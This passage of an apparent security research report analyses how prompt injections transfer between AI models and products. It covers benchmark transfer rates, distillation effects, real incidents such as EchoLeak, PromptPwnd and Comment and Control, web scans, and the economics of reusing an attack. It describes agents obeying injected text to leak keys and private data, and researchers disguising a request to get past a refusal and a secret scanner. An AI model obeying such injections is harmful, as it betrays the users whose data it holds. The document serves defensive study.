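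An unreliable injection is less of a problem for an attacker who can deliver it repeatedly. If it works half the time and the attempts are independent, three deliveries give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, but each delivery also gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

### Near-identical texts

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked widely with only small changes. They converted the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked texts whose numbers were very similar, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios.

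The largest of the five groups had 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All of them told the model that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake set of controls, which made the attacker's instructions appear to have special authority. The researchers take this spread as a sign of weaknesses in something the models share, such as training to follow instructions.

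This is evidence of template reuse, but it does not show that any single text worked against every model in every scenario. Each text counts as a success against one model in one scenario, so the group covers at most 63 of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios, or a third. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, a single participant wrote all the texts, so one person with a good template can account for many apparently separate successes.

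More general strategies also worked on models from different developers. The researchers sorted all attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them by success rate. Inserting fake reasoning steps ranked in the top three against each of OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and models with published weights as groups. But when they ranked strategies separately for tool-use, coding and computer-use agents, only one strategy made the top three for more than one type of agent. The type of product may therefore matter more than the model's developer when an attacker chooses a strategy. The evidence is weak, though, because attackers had different goals in the three settings and most strategies had similar success rates, between 3% and 4.3%.

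### Transfer compared with the base rate

The Arena's attacks came from participants who chose where to spend their effort. TRAP, a benchmark for web agents, avoids this problem by trying the same attacks on every model (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*). It combines 18 tasks on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, with 35 injections each, for a total of 630 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

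GPT-5 was the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding against it in 80 of 630 cases (13%). On average, 82.5% of those 80 attacks also worked on each of the other models. The table compares each transfer rate with the base rate, which is the share of all 630 cases in which the attack worked on that model.

| Other model | Base rate | GPT-5's successes that worked on it | Ratio to base rate | Its successes that worked on GPT-5 |
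|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90.0% | 4.4 | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% | 2.6 | 32.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% | 3.0 | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% | 2.0 | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 56.7% |

Korgul and colleagues report transfer rates for every pair of models in both directions. All 30 exceed the target model's base rate, by factors of 1.8 to 4.5. This is strong evidence that models from different developers share weaknesses, at least in this set-up.

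The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows entirely from attacks succeeding less often on GPT-5. The published percentages imply that 72 cases worked on both GPT-5 and Claude, which is 90% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 and 56% of the 128 that worked on Claude. Each percentage is 4.4 times the overall attack success rate on the other model. These two ratios are always equal when researchers try every case on both models.

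On average, 70% of the attacks that succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick also worked on each of the other models. But Maverick completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so many attacks may have failed on it simply because it was bad at using websites. A low attack success rate is enough to make the attacks that do succeed look highly transferable, even when the model isn't especially secure.

Part of the overlap also comes from an easily visible feature, the use of a button instead of a link. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5 and 113 of the 128 against Claude. The researchers alternated between buttons and links, so about 315 of the cases probably used buttons, and about 36% of those succeeded against Claude. An attacker who already knows that buttons work better would therefore gain less from testing on GPT-5 first, because a success there raises the chance of success on Claude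 by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.4.

### Developing against the most resistant model

Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop injections against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The Arena results support this. The arithmetic above doesn't undermine it, because the 90% matters to an attacker whatever its cause.

Finding a first successful attack takes more attempts against a harder target. At the competition's rates, one success took about 200 attempts against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who only wants to reach weak models may do better starting with a weak one, since attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL still worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. The harder target is more useful to an attacker who doesn't know which model a product runs or wants to reach many products at once.

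Both studies also kept the scaffold the same, but an attacker who moves to a product with a different model usually faces a different scaffold too. Moving the email-competition prompts from an email assistant to a coding agent cut their success rate on GPT-4o to about 64% of its original level. If switching to a weaker model left 60% of attacks working, and the scaffold change had the same effect, about 38% would still work after both changes. This is a rough illustration, because the two losses may not be independent. The Arena's organisers also asked providers to turn off their filters, so text that works against Opus there may be easy for a filter to catch.

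An attacker can also reuse a model that writes injections. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack GPT-5.6-Terra. With ten tries per case, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna, which it had never attacked in training.

### Attacks that stay within a family

Some injections largely fail to transfer between model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests GCG, a method that uses a model's internal calculations to choose a string of text that makes the model more likely to obey the injection. The string often looks like nonsense to a person. The researchers optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

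Strings made for a single task worked 61.3% of the time on the original model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strings meant to work across tasks worked less often on the original model (47.5%) but more often on Qwen3-32B (36.0%) and Gemini (7.7%). On Qwen3-32B, the general strings kept about three quarters of their original success rate and the single-task strings about 40%.

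The contrast with the Arena probably arises because a fake simulation or a false claim of authority depends on meanings that every large model has learned, while an optimised string depends on details of the weights. Related models share more of those details. They may also share the markers that separate a user's messages from other text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) found that attacks imitating one model's markers work better on models with similar markers.

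Model family is therefore a reasonable guide to how far this kind of automated attack will transfer, but a poor guide for attacks in ordinary language. Models within a family can also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. In the Arena, participants succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

### New versions of a model

Developers replace their models every few months, so the model behind a product may change before an attacker's injection reaches it. In the clearest comparison, the Arena's set of 2,679 attacks had a success rate of 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

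The comparison put the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it. This can't explain the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it 37% of the time, still more than twice the rate on Gemini 3 Pro.

Given the two rates, at most 16/45, or 36%, of the attacks that worked on the older model could also have worked on its successor. This limit should be compared with the repeat-run rate, because some of the attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed if run on it again.

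OpenAI's models show a similar decline. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed prompts from the email competition, the prompts worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. At most 39% of the prompts that worked on GPT-4o can have worked on GPT-5. The researchers gave the emails to both GPT-5 models in a format that marks text as coming from a tool, so the change of model may not account for the whole decline.

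More than a fifth of the prompts still worked on GPT-5, although participants had written them for much weaker models. An attacker with a large collection could expect some prompts to keep working after a similar change of model, without any new work. The number that will survive is hard to predict from existing benchmarks. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on earlier agent benchmarks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, had succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks, but the replayed prompts succeeded 32% of the time.

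On newer models, the same researchers tested the strategies behind earlier attacks instead of reusing their text. They had GPT-5.4 extract 12 groups of techniques from successful attacks and then write 500 new prompts based on them, without feedback from the targets. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). The success rate was higher on GPT-5.4-mini despite its higher version number, perhaps because it is a smaller model. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often by revising the prompts that failed.

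*INFUSE* (2026) also shows that newer models aren't always safer. Across the 19 models it covers, injections succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The success rate was highest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, at 41.9%, compared with 33.8% on the much older GPT-4o-mini. Companies often choose small, fast models to save money, so a product can become easier to attack when its developer switches to a newer but cheaper model.

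Expensive models are still becoming more resistant. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But scores on known attacks can overstate such gains. The Arena's organisers give each participating developer the attacks that succeeded against its models, and a developer that trains on these attacks may improve more against them than against new ones.

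### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Transfer rates compare two models at a time, so they don't directly show how many different texts an attacker would need to break most of a large group of models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this called Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). SAR is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

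Let *M* be the number of models and *C*(*x*) the set of models that input *x* breaks. To break at least a share *q* of the pool, the attacker needs a set of inputs *V* whose combined coverage is large enough:

SAR(*q*) = (1/*M*) × the smallest |*V*| for which |⋃ *C*(*x*)| ≥ *qM*, with the union taken over all *x* in *V*

If one text breaks six of ten systems, a second breaks three of the other four, and no single text breaks nine, then 90% coverage takes two texts and the score is 2/10, or 0.2. If each text broke only one system, the same coverage would take nine texts and the score would be 0.9. A low score means a few texts can break most of the pool. If no set of texts can reach the chosen share, the score is 1 by definition.

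The TRAP results are detailed enough to apply this measure to injections. Of the 80 cases that worked on GPT-5, 8 failed on Claude, 17 on Gemini, 15 on GPT-OSS, 9 on DeepSeek and 21 on Llama. These failures total 70, so at least 10 of the 80 cases worked on all six models, even if no case failed on more than one. So for at least one of the 18 tasks, a single text could compromise every model in the pool, which gives a score of 1/6, the lowest possible for six models. This result applies only to the same task in the same scaffold, but the models came from five different developers.

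Finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is usually too hard. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate its size by searching for an input that breaks as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. This can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose one text breaks models 1, 2, 4 and 5, another breaks 1, 2 and 3, and a third breaks 4, 5 and 6. The procedure picks the first text and then has to add the other two to cover models 3 and 6, although those two alone would have covered all six models. The search can also miss inputs, so the estimates are upper limits on the true number.

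### What distilled models inherit

Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama. These models have different weights from R1 and from each other, but training on the same outputs could give them similar weaknesses.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two pools of models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus 4.6. The medium pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the large pool had eight models from five developers. The table gives the average number of inputs the search needed to break every model in the pool.

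| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (6 models) | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Large (8 models) | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

After both rounds, the attacker needed 47% fewer inputs for the medium pool and 29% fewer for the large one. Most of the reduction came from Claude's outputs in the medium pool and from DeepSeek's in the large one, so neither teacher consistently had the larger effect.

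These results all concern jailbreaks, not injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model answer a harmful request it should refuse. The researchers used the internal workings of open models to find strings of text that worked as jailbreaks when added to such requests. Refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring instructions in an email are different skills, but developers teach both in the later stages of training. Distillation might therefore spread weaknesses to injection in a similar way, though these results don't show that it does.

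Even for jailbreaks, a lower score may mean that the models' weaknesses have become more alike or that each model has become easier to break. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and the researchers count a model as compromised even if it answers the harmful request without any added text. In a separate pool of ten small models, the score for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after distillation, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests that shared weaknesses contributed to the drop, although the two measures need not change in proportion.

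A simpler experiment separates the two causes better. The researchers trained 20 image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned them on labels from one teacher. Afterwards, breaking 85% of the classifiers took substantially fewer different attacks, though each classifier was not noticeably easier or harder to attack individually. Digit classifiers are very different from language models, but the result shows that a common teacher can make weaknesses overlap without making each model weaker. A comparable test for injections would run the same attacks on a set of language models before and after distillation, and check whether successes overlap more than the change in each model's attack success rate would predict.

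## Reported injections that worked on several products

Security researchers have published several cases in which one injection, or one template, worked on more than one real product. A case supports the idea of reuse through a shared model only if the products ran the same model and had little else in common. Products can also share scaffold code, for example when several companies build on the same code editor. Others share a design but not code, for example when their developers each chose to display images from any web address that appears in the model's answer.

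When an injection worked on products built on several vendors' models, the cause may be weaknesses that many models share, like those found in the Arena, or a design that is dangerous with any model that obeys the injection. Such a case is therefore not evidence of reuse through a shared model.

| Case | Published | Products | What the products shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks through links and images | June 2025 to July 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude, Mozilla Tabstack | Design |
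| PromptPwnd | Late 2025 | GitHub workflows using Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub AI Inference | Design |
| IDEsaster | December 2025 | At least ten code editors and coding assistants | Editor code in some, design in the rest |
| Recommendation poisoning | February 2026 | Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok | Design |
| Comment and Control | April 2026 | Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action, GitHub Copilot Agent | Design |
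| Claude Code Action flaw | June 2026 | Code repositories using the same add-on | Scaffold code, and usually the model family |

### Leaking data through links and images

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. An attacker sent an employee an email containing an injection, and when the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved that email along with other documents. The injection made Copilot put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, said no customers had been affected, and listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

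Researchers had already reported similar leaks through images in ChatGPT and Google's Bard in 2023. Most of the new work was specific to Copilot, where Aim's researchers had to get past Microsoft's injection filter, its removal of outside links, and its list of permitted image sources.

An attack on Anthropic's Claude leaked data through links instead of images. Willison explains in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* that Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. This should have stopped an injection from making Claude open an address built from private data, but the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul made a site with a separate link for each letter, and an injection on the site got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after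 another. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It paid no bounty and stopped the tool from following such links.

In Mozilla Tabstack, the data left through a web form. Brave reported that flaw on May 13, 2026, and Mozilla confirmed a fix on June 1.

All three products let a model read private data, read text from strangers, and send requests to outside addresses. An attacker can use the same general approach on any product that combines these abilities, but has to work out new injection text and a new way to send the data out each time. Microsoft's fix for Copilot did not protect Claude.

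### Agents on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its automation service can start an AI agent whenever someone files a bug report, known as an issue, or proposes a change. On a public project, anyone can usually do either.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a flaw that the security company Aikido found in many of these automated workflows. A vulnerable workflow pastes a stranger's text into the agent's prompt and gives the agent secret access keys and tools for editing the project. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI project, using test keys. An injection in an issue made the agent publish the keys in that issue's text. Google fixed its project within four days. At least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same flaw.

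The risk depended heavily on each project's settings, even among projects running the same agent on the same model. By default, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only when the person who triggers them has permission to edit the project. Daelman reports that the researchers could almost always leak a privileged key when a project had turned this check off for Claude Code. Codex was vulnerable only if the project had also changed a second setting.

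In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published a related attack called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan confirmed it on one agent each from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker's text made the agents leak the project's keys. According to Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, the text reached Claude Code through the title of a proposed change, Gemini CLI through comments, and Copilot through hidden text in an issue. The attacker had to fit the text to each agent, so this is reuse of a template or strategy. All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but VibeCodeHQ reports that none issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory.

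Claude Code runs Anthropic's models and Gemini CLI runs Google's, so a shared model can't explain why the attack worked on both. Copilot offers models from several developers and may have been running the same model as one of the other two, but the case doesn't show whether that mattered.

Microsoft (2026) found a flaw in Claude Code Action, an add-on shared by many projects that runs Claude inside GitHub's automation service. The add-on could hide secret keys from the commands the agent ran, but not from the agent's separate tool for reading files, which could read the keys from a system file. Microsoft's researchers disguised their request so that Claude did not refuse it and GitHub's scanner did not recognise the leaked key. They reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 by blocking access to the sensitive files.

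Every project that ran the vulnerable version of the add-on in an exposed configuration had the same flaw, and the agent in each was normally a Claude model. An attacker could probably have used one injection on many of them with few changes. The attack depended on both the add-on and the model, because the model still had to follow the injected instructions. Anthropic could block this attack by changing only the add-on, which suggests that the shared code mattered more than the shared model.

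### Many code editors at once

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and assistants over six months. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline, and 24 of the flaws received CVE identifiers. Marzouk named the collection IDEsaster and was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor tested.

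The attacks combined an injection with ordinary features of the editor. In one attack, the agent wrote private data into a web address inside a file, and the editor leaked the data by automatically looking up that address. Such features were fairly safe until an agent could write the file on a stranger's instructions.

Some of the products share a lot of code. Cursor and Windsurf are modified versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and Copilot and Cline can run as extensions inside it. But Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* also lists products from JetBrains and Zed, which have their own editors. Shared code explains only some of the overlap, and the rest comes from similar features in different editors. Many of these products let the user choose the model, so the results show little about any particular model.

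The number of CVE identifiers is a poor measure of how widely an injection can be reused. Vendors and researchers usually register flaws separately for each product, so one technique that affects eight editors can lead to eight identifiers. Comment and Control, however, affected three companies' agents and was assigned none.

### Text written for any model

Some people write injections without knowing which product will process them. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses. Free software was available to generate the buttons.

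The same template could target Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok with a different link for each. Microsoft gives no success rates, but says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. The template could be reused mostly because each assistant let a link fill in the user's request. The injected text reached the model as the user's message, so the injection didn't depend on the model treating third-party data as an instruction.

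Academics and job applicants have also hidden instructions in documents that an AI might evaluate. The newspaper Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. Some applicants hide recommendations in their résumés. These are attempts at reuse because the writer can't know which model will read the document, but how often they changed a decision is mostly unknown.

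*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the largest study of injections on public websites. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections, added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections and sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections.

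Much of this repetition comes from site owners reusing their own templates rather than attackers copying each other. Four of the ten most common templates appeared on only one host each. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed message indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Almost the same number of hosts had an unusual page header called X-LLM, so most of those copies probably come from a single piece of server configuration.

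Many of the site owners were defending their content from AI systems that collect it. The study found about 4,100 injections meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 13 that tried to extract secrets. Very few were aimed at a particular company's models. Headers naming ChatGPT or OpenAI accounted for 38 of the 15,387.

Most of the texts were also weak. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text. The models had no tools, so the tests don't measure what would happen in a complete agent. They do show that people copy injections widely even when the injections rarely work.

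### Candidates for reuse through a shared model

None of these cases clearly shows that an injection worked on several independently built products because they ran the same model, though three real-world cases come close in different ways. The closest evidence from real products is still the laboratory comparison of Cursor and Copilot with the same model selected.

The Claude Code Action flaw involved many projects that probably ran similar models, but they also ran the same add-on.

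The second case is an injection that copies itself between documents. Willison describes how the researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that Copilot for Word used as source material. Copilot followed the instructions and could also copy them into the new document, where they could take effect again the next time someone used it with Copilot. The injection can therefore spread between users without further work from the attacker. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days to respond before publishing, but there was still no fix for the whole class of attack. This all happened within one product, so every copy was processed through the same scaffold, by a model the same vendor chose.

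The third injection is the only one aimed at one developer's models in any product. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a web page with a hidden string labelled as a trigger for Anthropic's models to refuse. Sewani treats the string as an imitation of an internal control code, but Anthropic has published a real test string with a similar label, which developers use to check how their products handle refusals. If the string on the page was the real one, it could have interrupted any product that passed it to a Claude model supporting the test. The injection would then have been reusable because the products shared a model, but it would have relied on a deliberate feature rather than a weakness from training. It could only have stopped a product from answering, and there is no evidence that it ever did.

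### Criminal use

There is much less evidence of criminals reusing injections than of researchers doing so. Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found few injections designed to steal data, and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of the examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

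Sewani's report, published the same week, came closer to describing organised activity, citing similar templates on several websites as a sign of shared tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation because people can copy a well-known phrase from a blog post.

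Some attempts are clearly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against a review system in use. It also found two websites with the same instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The account had the same name as one of the sites, so one person probably ran both sites. One of them is also among Sewani's ten examples, so adding up different companies' reports would count it twice.

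The clearest sign of someone preparing an injection for reuse comes from GitHub, where Microsoft saw someone attack an AI agent in a copy of a large open-source documentation project. The agent proposed adding malicious code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had accepted the change. Microsoft believes the person was testing which texts worked before using or disclosing them. A copy can have the same workflow as the original, so an attacker can test on it without alerting the maintainers. Microsoft does not report that the person later attacked the original.

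None of these reports documents a criminal successfully reusing an injection that worked on one product against others built on the same model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such attacks would be hard to find. A victim may never learn why an agent leaked a file, and a company can fix the problem without publishing anything.

Researchers mostly report injections that worked. Someone who tries an injection on eight products and breaks three will usually write about those three, so we can't use disclosures to calculate how often injections transfer between products. Willison describes one exception, a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal its secrets. Researchers also tend to study products they can easily test. This may be why coding agents on public projects appear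 so often, since agents inside companies are much harder for outsiders to examine.

Web scans can miss the most targeted attacks. They search public pages for known phrases, so they don't cover private email and may miss new wording. An attacker can also show an injection only to certain visitors. Paul's site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so an ordinary web crawler would have received a harmless page.

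## How reuse spreads the cost of finding an injection

Nobody has documented a criminal making money by reusing one injection across many products, but simple arithmetic shows when this would be profitable. That depends mostly on which costs the attacker pays once and which recur for every target.

### When an attack breaks even

Let *D* be the discovery cost, which is what the attacker spends once to find an injection that works. The attacker then tries it on *N* deployments. Each try costs *c* for adapting and delivering the text, succeeds with probability *r*, and brings in *V* if it succeeds. On average, each deployment adds *rV* − *c*, so the expected profit is

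Profit = *N*(*rV* − *c*) − *D*

If *rV* is greater than *c*, the attack pays once

*N* > *D* / (*rV* − *c*)

If *rV* is no greater than *c*, the attack can't pay however many deployments the attacker reaches.

In an invented example, an injection costs $50,000 to find and $4 per deployment to use, and each success gains the attacker $200. If *r* is 0.37, the rate at which the email-competition prompts worked on GPT-4o in a coding agent, each deployment brings in $74 on average, or $70 after the $4 cost, and the attacker breaks even at 715 deployments.

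| Deployments tried | Discovery cost per deployment | Total cost per deployment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500 | $504 | −$43,000 |
| 1,000 | $50 | $54 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $9 | $650,000 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $4.50 | $6,950,000 |

The discovery cost per deployment falls towards zero as the attacker reaches more deployments, while the $4 stays the same. The next table changes one value at a time.

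| Change | Deployments needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 715 |
| *D* doubles to $100,000 | 1,429 |
| *r* halves to 0.185 | 1,516 |
| *c* doubles to $8 | 758 |
| *c* rises to $74 | No number is enough |

Doubling *D* raises the break-even point much more than doubling *c*, but it adds $50,000 to the discovery cost, while doubling *c* adds only $4 per deployment. Adding the same amount to each gives a fairer comparison. An extra $66 on the discovery cost moves the break-even point from 715 deployments to 716, while an extra $66 on the cost per deployment moves it to 12,500. An attacker can cover a higher discovery cost by reaching more deployments, if enough exist, but can't cover a per-deployment cost that exceeds the average gain this way.

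The success rate also has a minimum, *c*/*V*, which is 2% in the example. Below that, each deployment costs more than it brings in.

### Defences that make attacks more expensive

Researchers sometimes justify a defence by how much more an attacker must spend to beat it. *SecPO* (2026), for example, describes a way to train models against injections that adapt to them. On Qwen3.6-27B, the training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and the number of queries to the target from 109 to 227.

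If the attacker has to repeat the search for every deployment, each one costs an extra $29. Adding that to the $4 in the example raises the break-even point from 715 deployments to 1,219. If the attacker can search once and reuse the result on 1,000 deployments, the extra cost is about 3 cents per deployment.

The training also cut attack success rates by about a factor of ten, which could matter far more if *r* fell too. In the example, cutting *r* from 0.37 to 0.037 would raise the break-even point to 14,706 deployments. But *SecPO* measures how often a search against the trained model succeeds, while *r* is how often a text that has already succeeded works again elsewhere. A defence can therefore make working injections rare without making each one less reusable.

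A defence that only makes an injection harder to find therefore gives little protection to a large group of similar deployments, because the attacker can reuse the injection against many of them. It does more for a product that few others resemble, because the attacker has fewer targets to justify the effort. To deter reuse through effort alone, a defence has to make the attacker repeat the work for each deployment.

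### How many attempts discovery takes

In the email competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted the submissions each team made before it first beat a defence, leaving out teams that never did. The last column below divides the average by 1,000, assuming the attacker can reuse the successful injection on 1,000 deployments.

| Defence | Average attempts before success | Standard deviation | Attempts per deployment |
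|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 0.09 |
| Detector of internal activity | 159 | 519 | 0.16 |
| Language model as judge | 506 | 948 | 0.51 |

Successful teams needed almost six times as many attempts against the judge model as against the classifier, a difference of 417 attempts for an attacker targeting a single product. If the attacker reuses the injection across 1,000 deployments, the difference is less than half an attempt per deployment.

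These averages describe few teams well. The standard deviations are much larger than the averages, and a team can't make fewer than zero attempts, so a small number of teams with very high counts must be raising the averages. Many teams probably succeeded in far fewer attempts. When many attackers are searching and their results can spread, the number of attempts the fastest ones need may matter more than the average.

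The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded. In the scenario that required stealing a profit forecast, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the classifier eventually did, compared with 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences combined. Suppose a share *p* of teams succeed after *s* attempts on average, and the rest give up after *f*. The number of attempts behind each success is then

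*s* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

In that scenario, successful teams made about 55 attempts before beating the classifier and 535 before beating the judge. If unsuccessful teams gave up after the same number of attempts, then counting their attempts too, each success took about 92 attempts against the classifier and 1,684 against the judge. That makes the judge look 18 times as hard to beat as the classifier, instead of 10 times. This correction is rough because the attempt counts seem to cover both of the competition's models and nobody has reported when unsuccessful teams gave up. But if an attacker can reuse the injection on 1,000 deployments, even 1,684 attempts come to fewer than two per deployment.

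Another bias makes discovery look easier than it is. Teams often worked out a trick in one scenario and reused it in the next, so some of the counts start from text that already nearly worked.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of PIMiner, a system in which one AI agent looks for ways to inject instructions into other agents and stores what it learns in a library of strategies. Building the library cost about $115 in queries to the attacking model and about $20 in queries to the targets. With a discovery cost of $135 and the other values from the example, an attacker would break even at two deployments.

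That would be too optimistic for the attacker, because the $135 leaves out the work of designing the system. PIMiner also reuses strategies instead of finished text, so it makes up to ten new attempts on each case, and those count toward *c*. Even so, the estimate suggests that real discovery costs could be far below $50,000. If they are, whether an attack pays depends almost entirely on *r*, *V* and *c*.

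### Scalable and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) calls an attack scalable if its cost barely depends on the number of people attacked, and targeted if it takes effort for each person. In one comparison, $2,800 pays for either 350 million spam emails or an hour's work on each of 386 people.

The targeted attacker reaches so few people that each target must be worth far more than average, and such people are rare. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull up the average. This helps explain why many people escape harm despite poor security, since attacks that take individual effort never reach them.

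In the later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calls an attack scalable if *C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*), meaning that the total cost much less than doubles when the number of targets doubles. For a reused injection, the total cost is *C*(*N*) = *D* + *cN*. In the example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 deployments raises the cost from $54,000 to $58,000, or 7%, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it from $450,000 to $850,000, or 89%. The attack is scalable only while *N* is well below *D*/*c*, which is 12,500 here.

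Herley argues that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of targets will stop an attack from being scalable, and suggests imposing such costs as a defence. But a small cost per deployment can do this and still leave the attack profitable. In the example, the attack is no longer scalable in this sense past 12,500 deployments, although each new deployment still brings in $70 more than it costs.

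Some injections have almost no per-deployment cost because many agents read the same text. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies agents that trade on financial markets and read a shared news feed. An attacker can write a false item with a language model for less than a cent and post it for almost nothing. In a simulation on past market data, one injected item made an agent place about $16,000 of orders. The attacker would make an estimated $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders, and so would recover even a $50,000 discovery cost from 5,000 agents. With private mailboxes, the attacker has to send a separate message to each one.

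The older theory also assumes that people do the tailoring. Herley classes fraudulent emails that use information about the recipient as attacks that don't scale, because someone has to look up the information. Language models weaken this assumption. At a cent per text, $2,800 would buy 280,000 tailored messages instead of 386 hours of human work, though that price doesn't cover researching each target.

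The hijacked agent can also do some of the attacker's research. In the email competition's profit-forecast scenario, the assistant looked up the figure, so the attacker didn't need to know it or which message contained it. The same injected text could in principle work on any mailbox with a similar forecast.

Tailoring an injection to a product is harder to automate than tailoring it to a person. An attacker who needs a product's system prompt, or has to test text against its filters, must gain access to that product and query it. The attacker may need to do this only once to target a thousand customers of the same product, whereas a thousand separately built products would each require more work.

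### Most deployments may be worth nothing

The $200 average gain is the least realistic number in the example. Many deployments hold nothing an attacker could sell, and many others can't take any action an attacker would want to cause.

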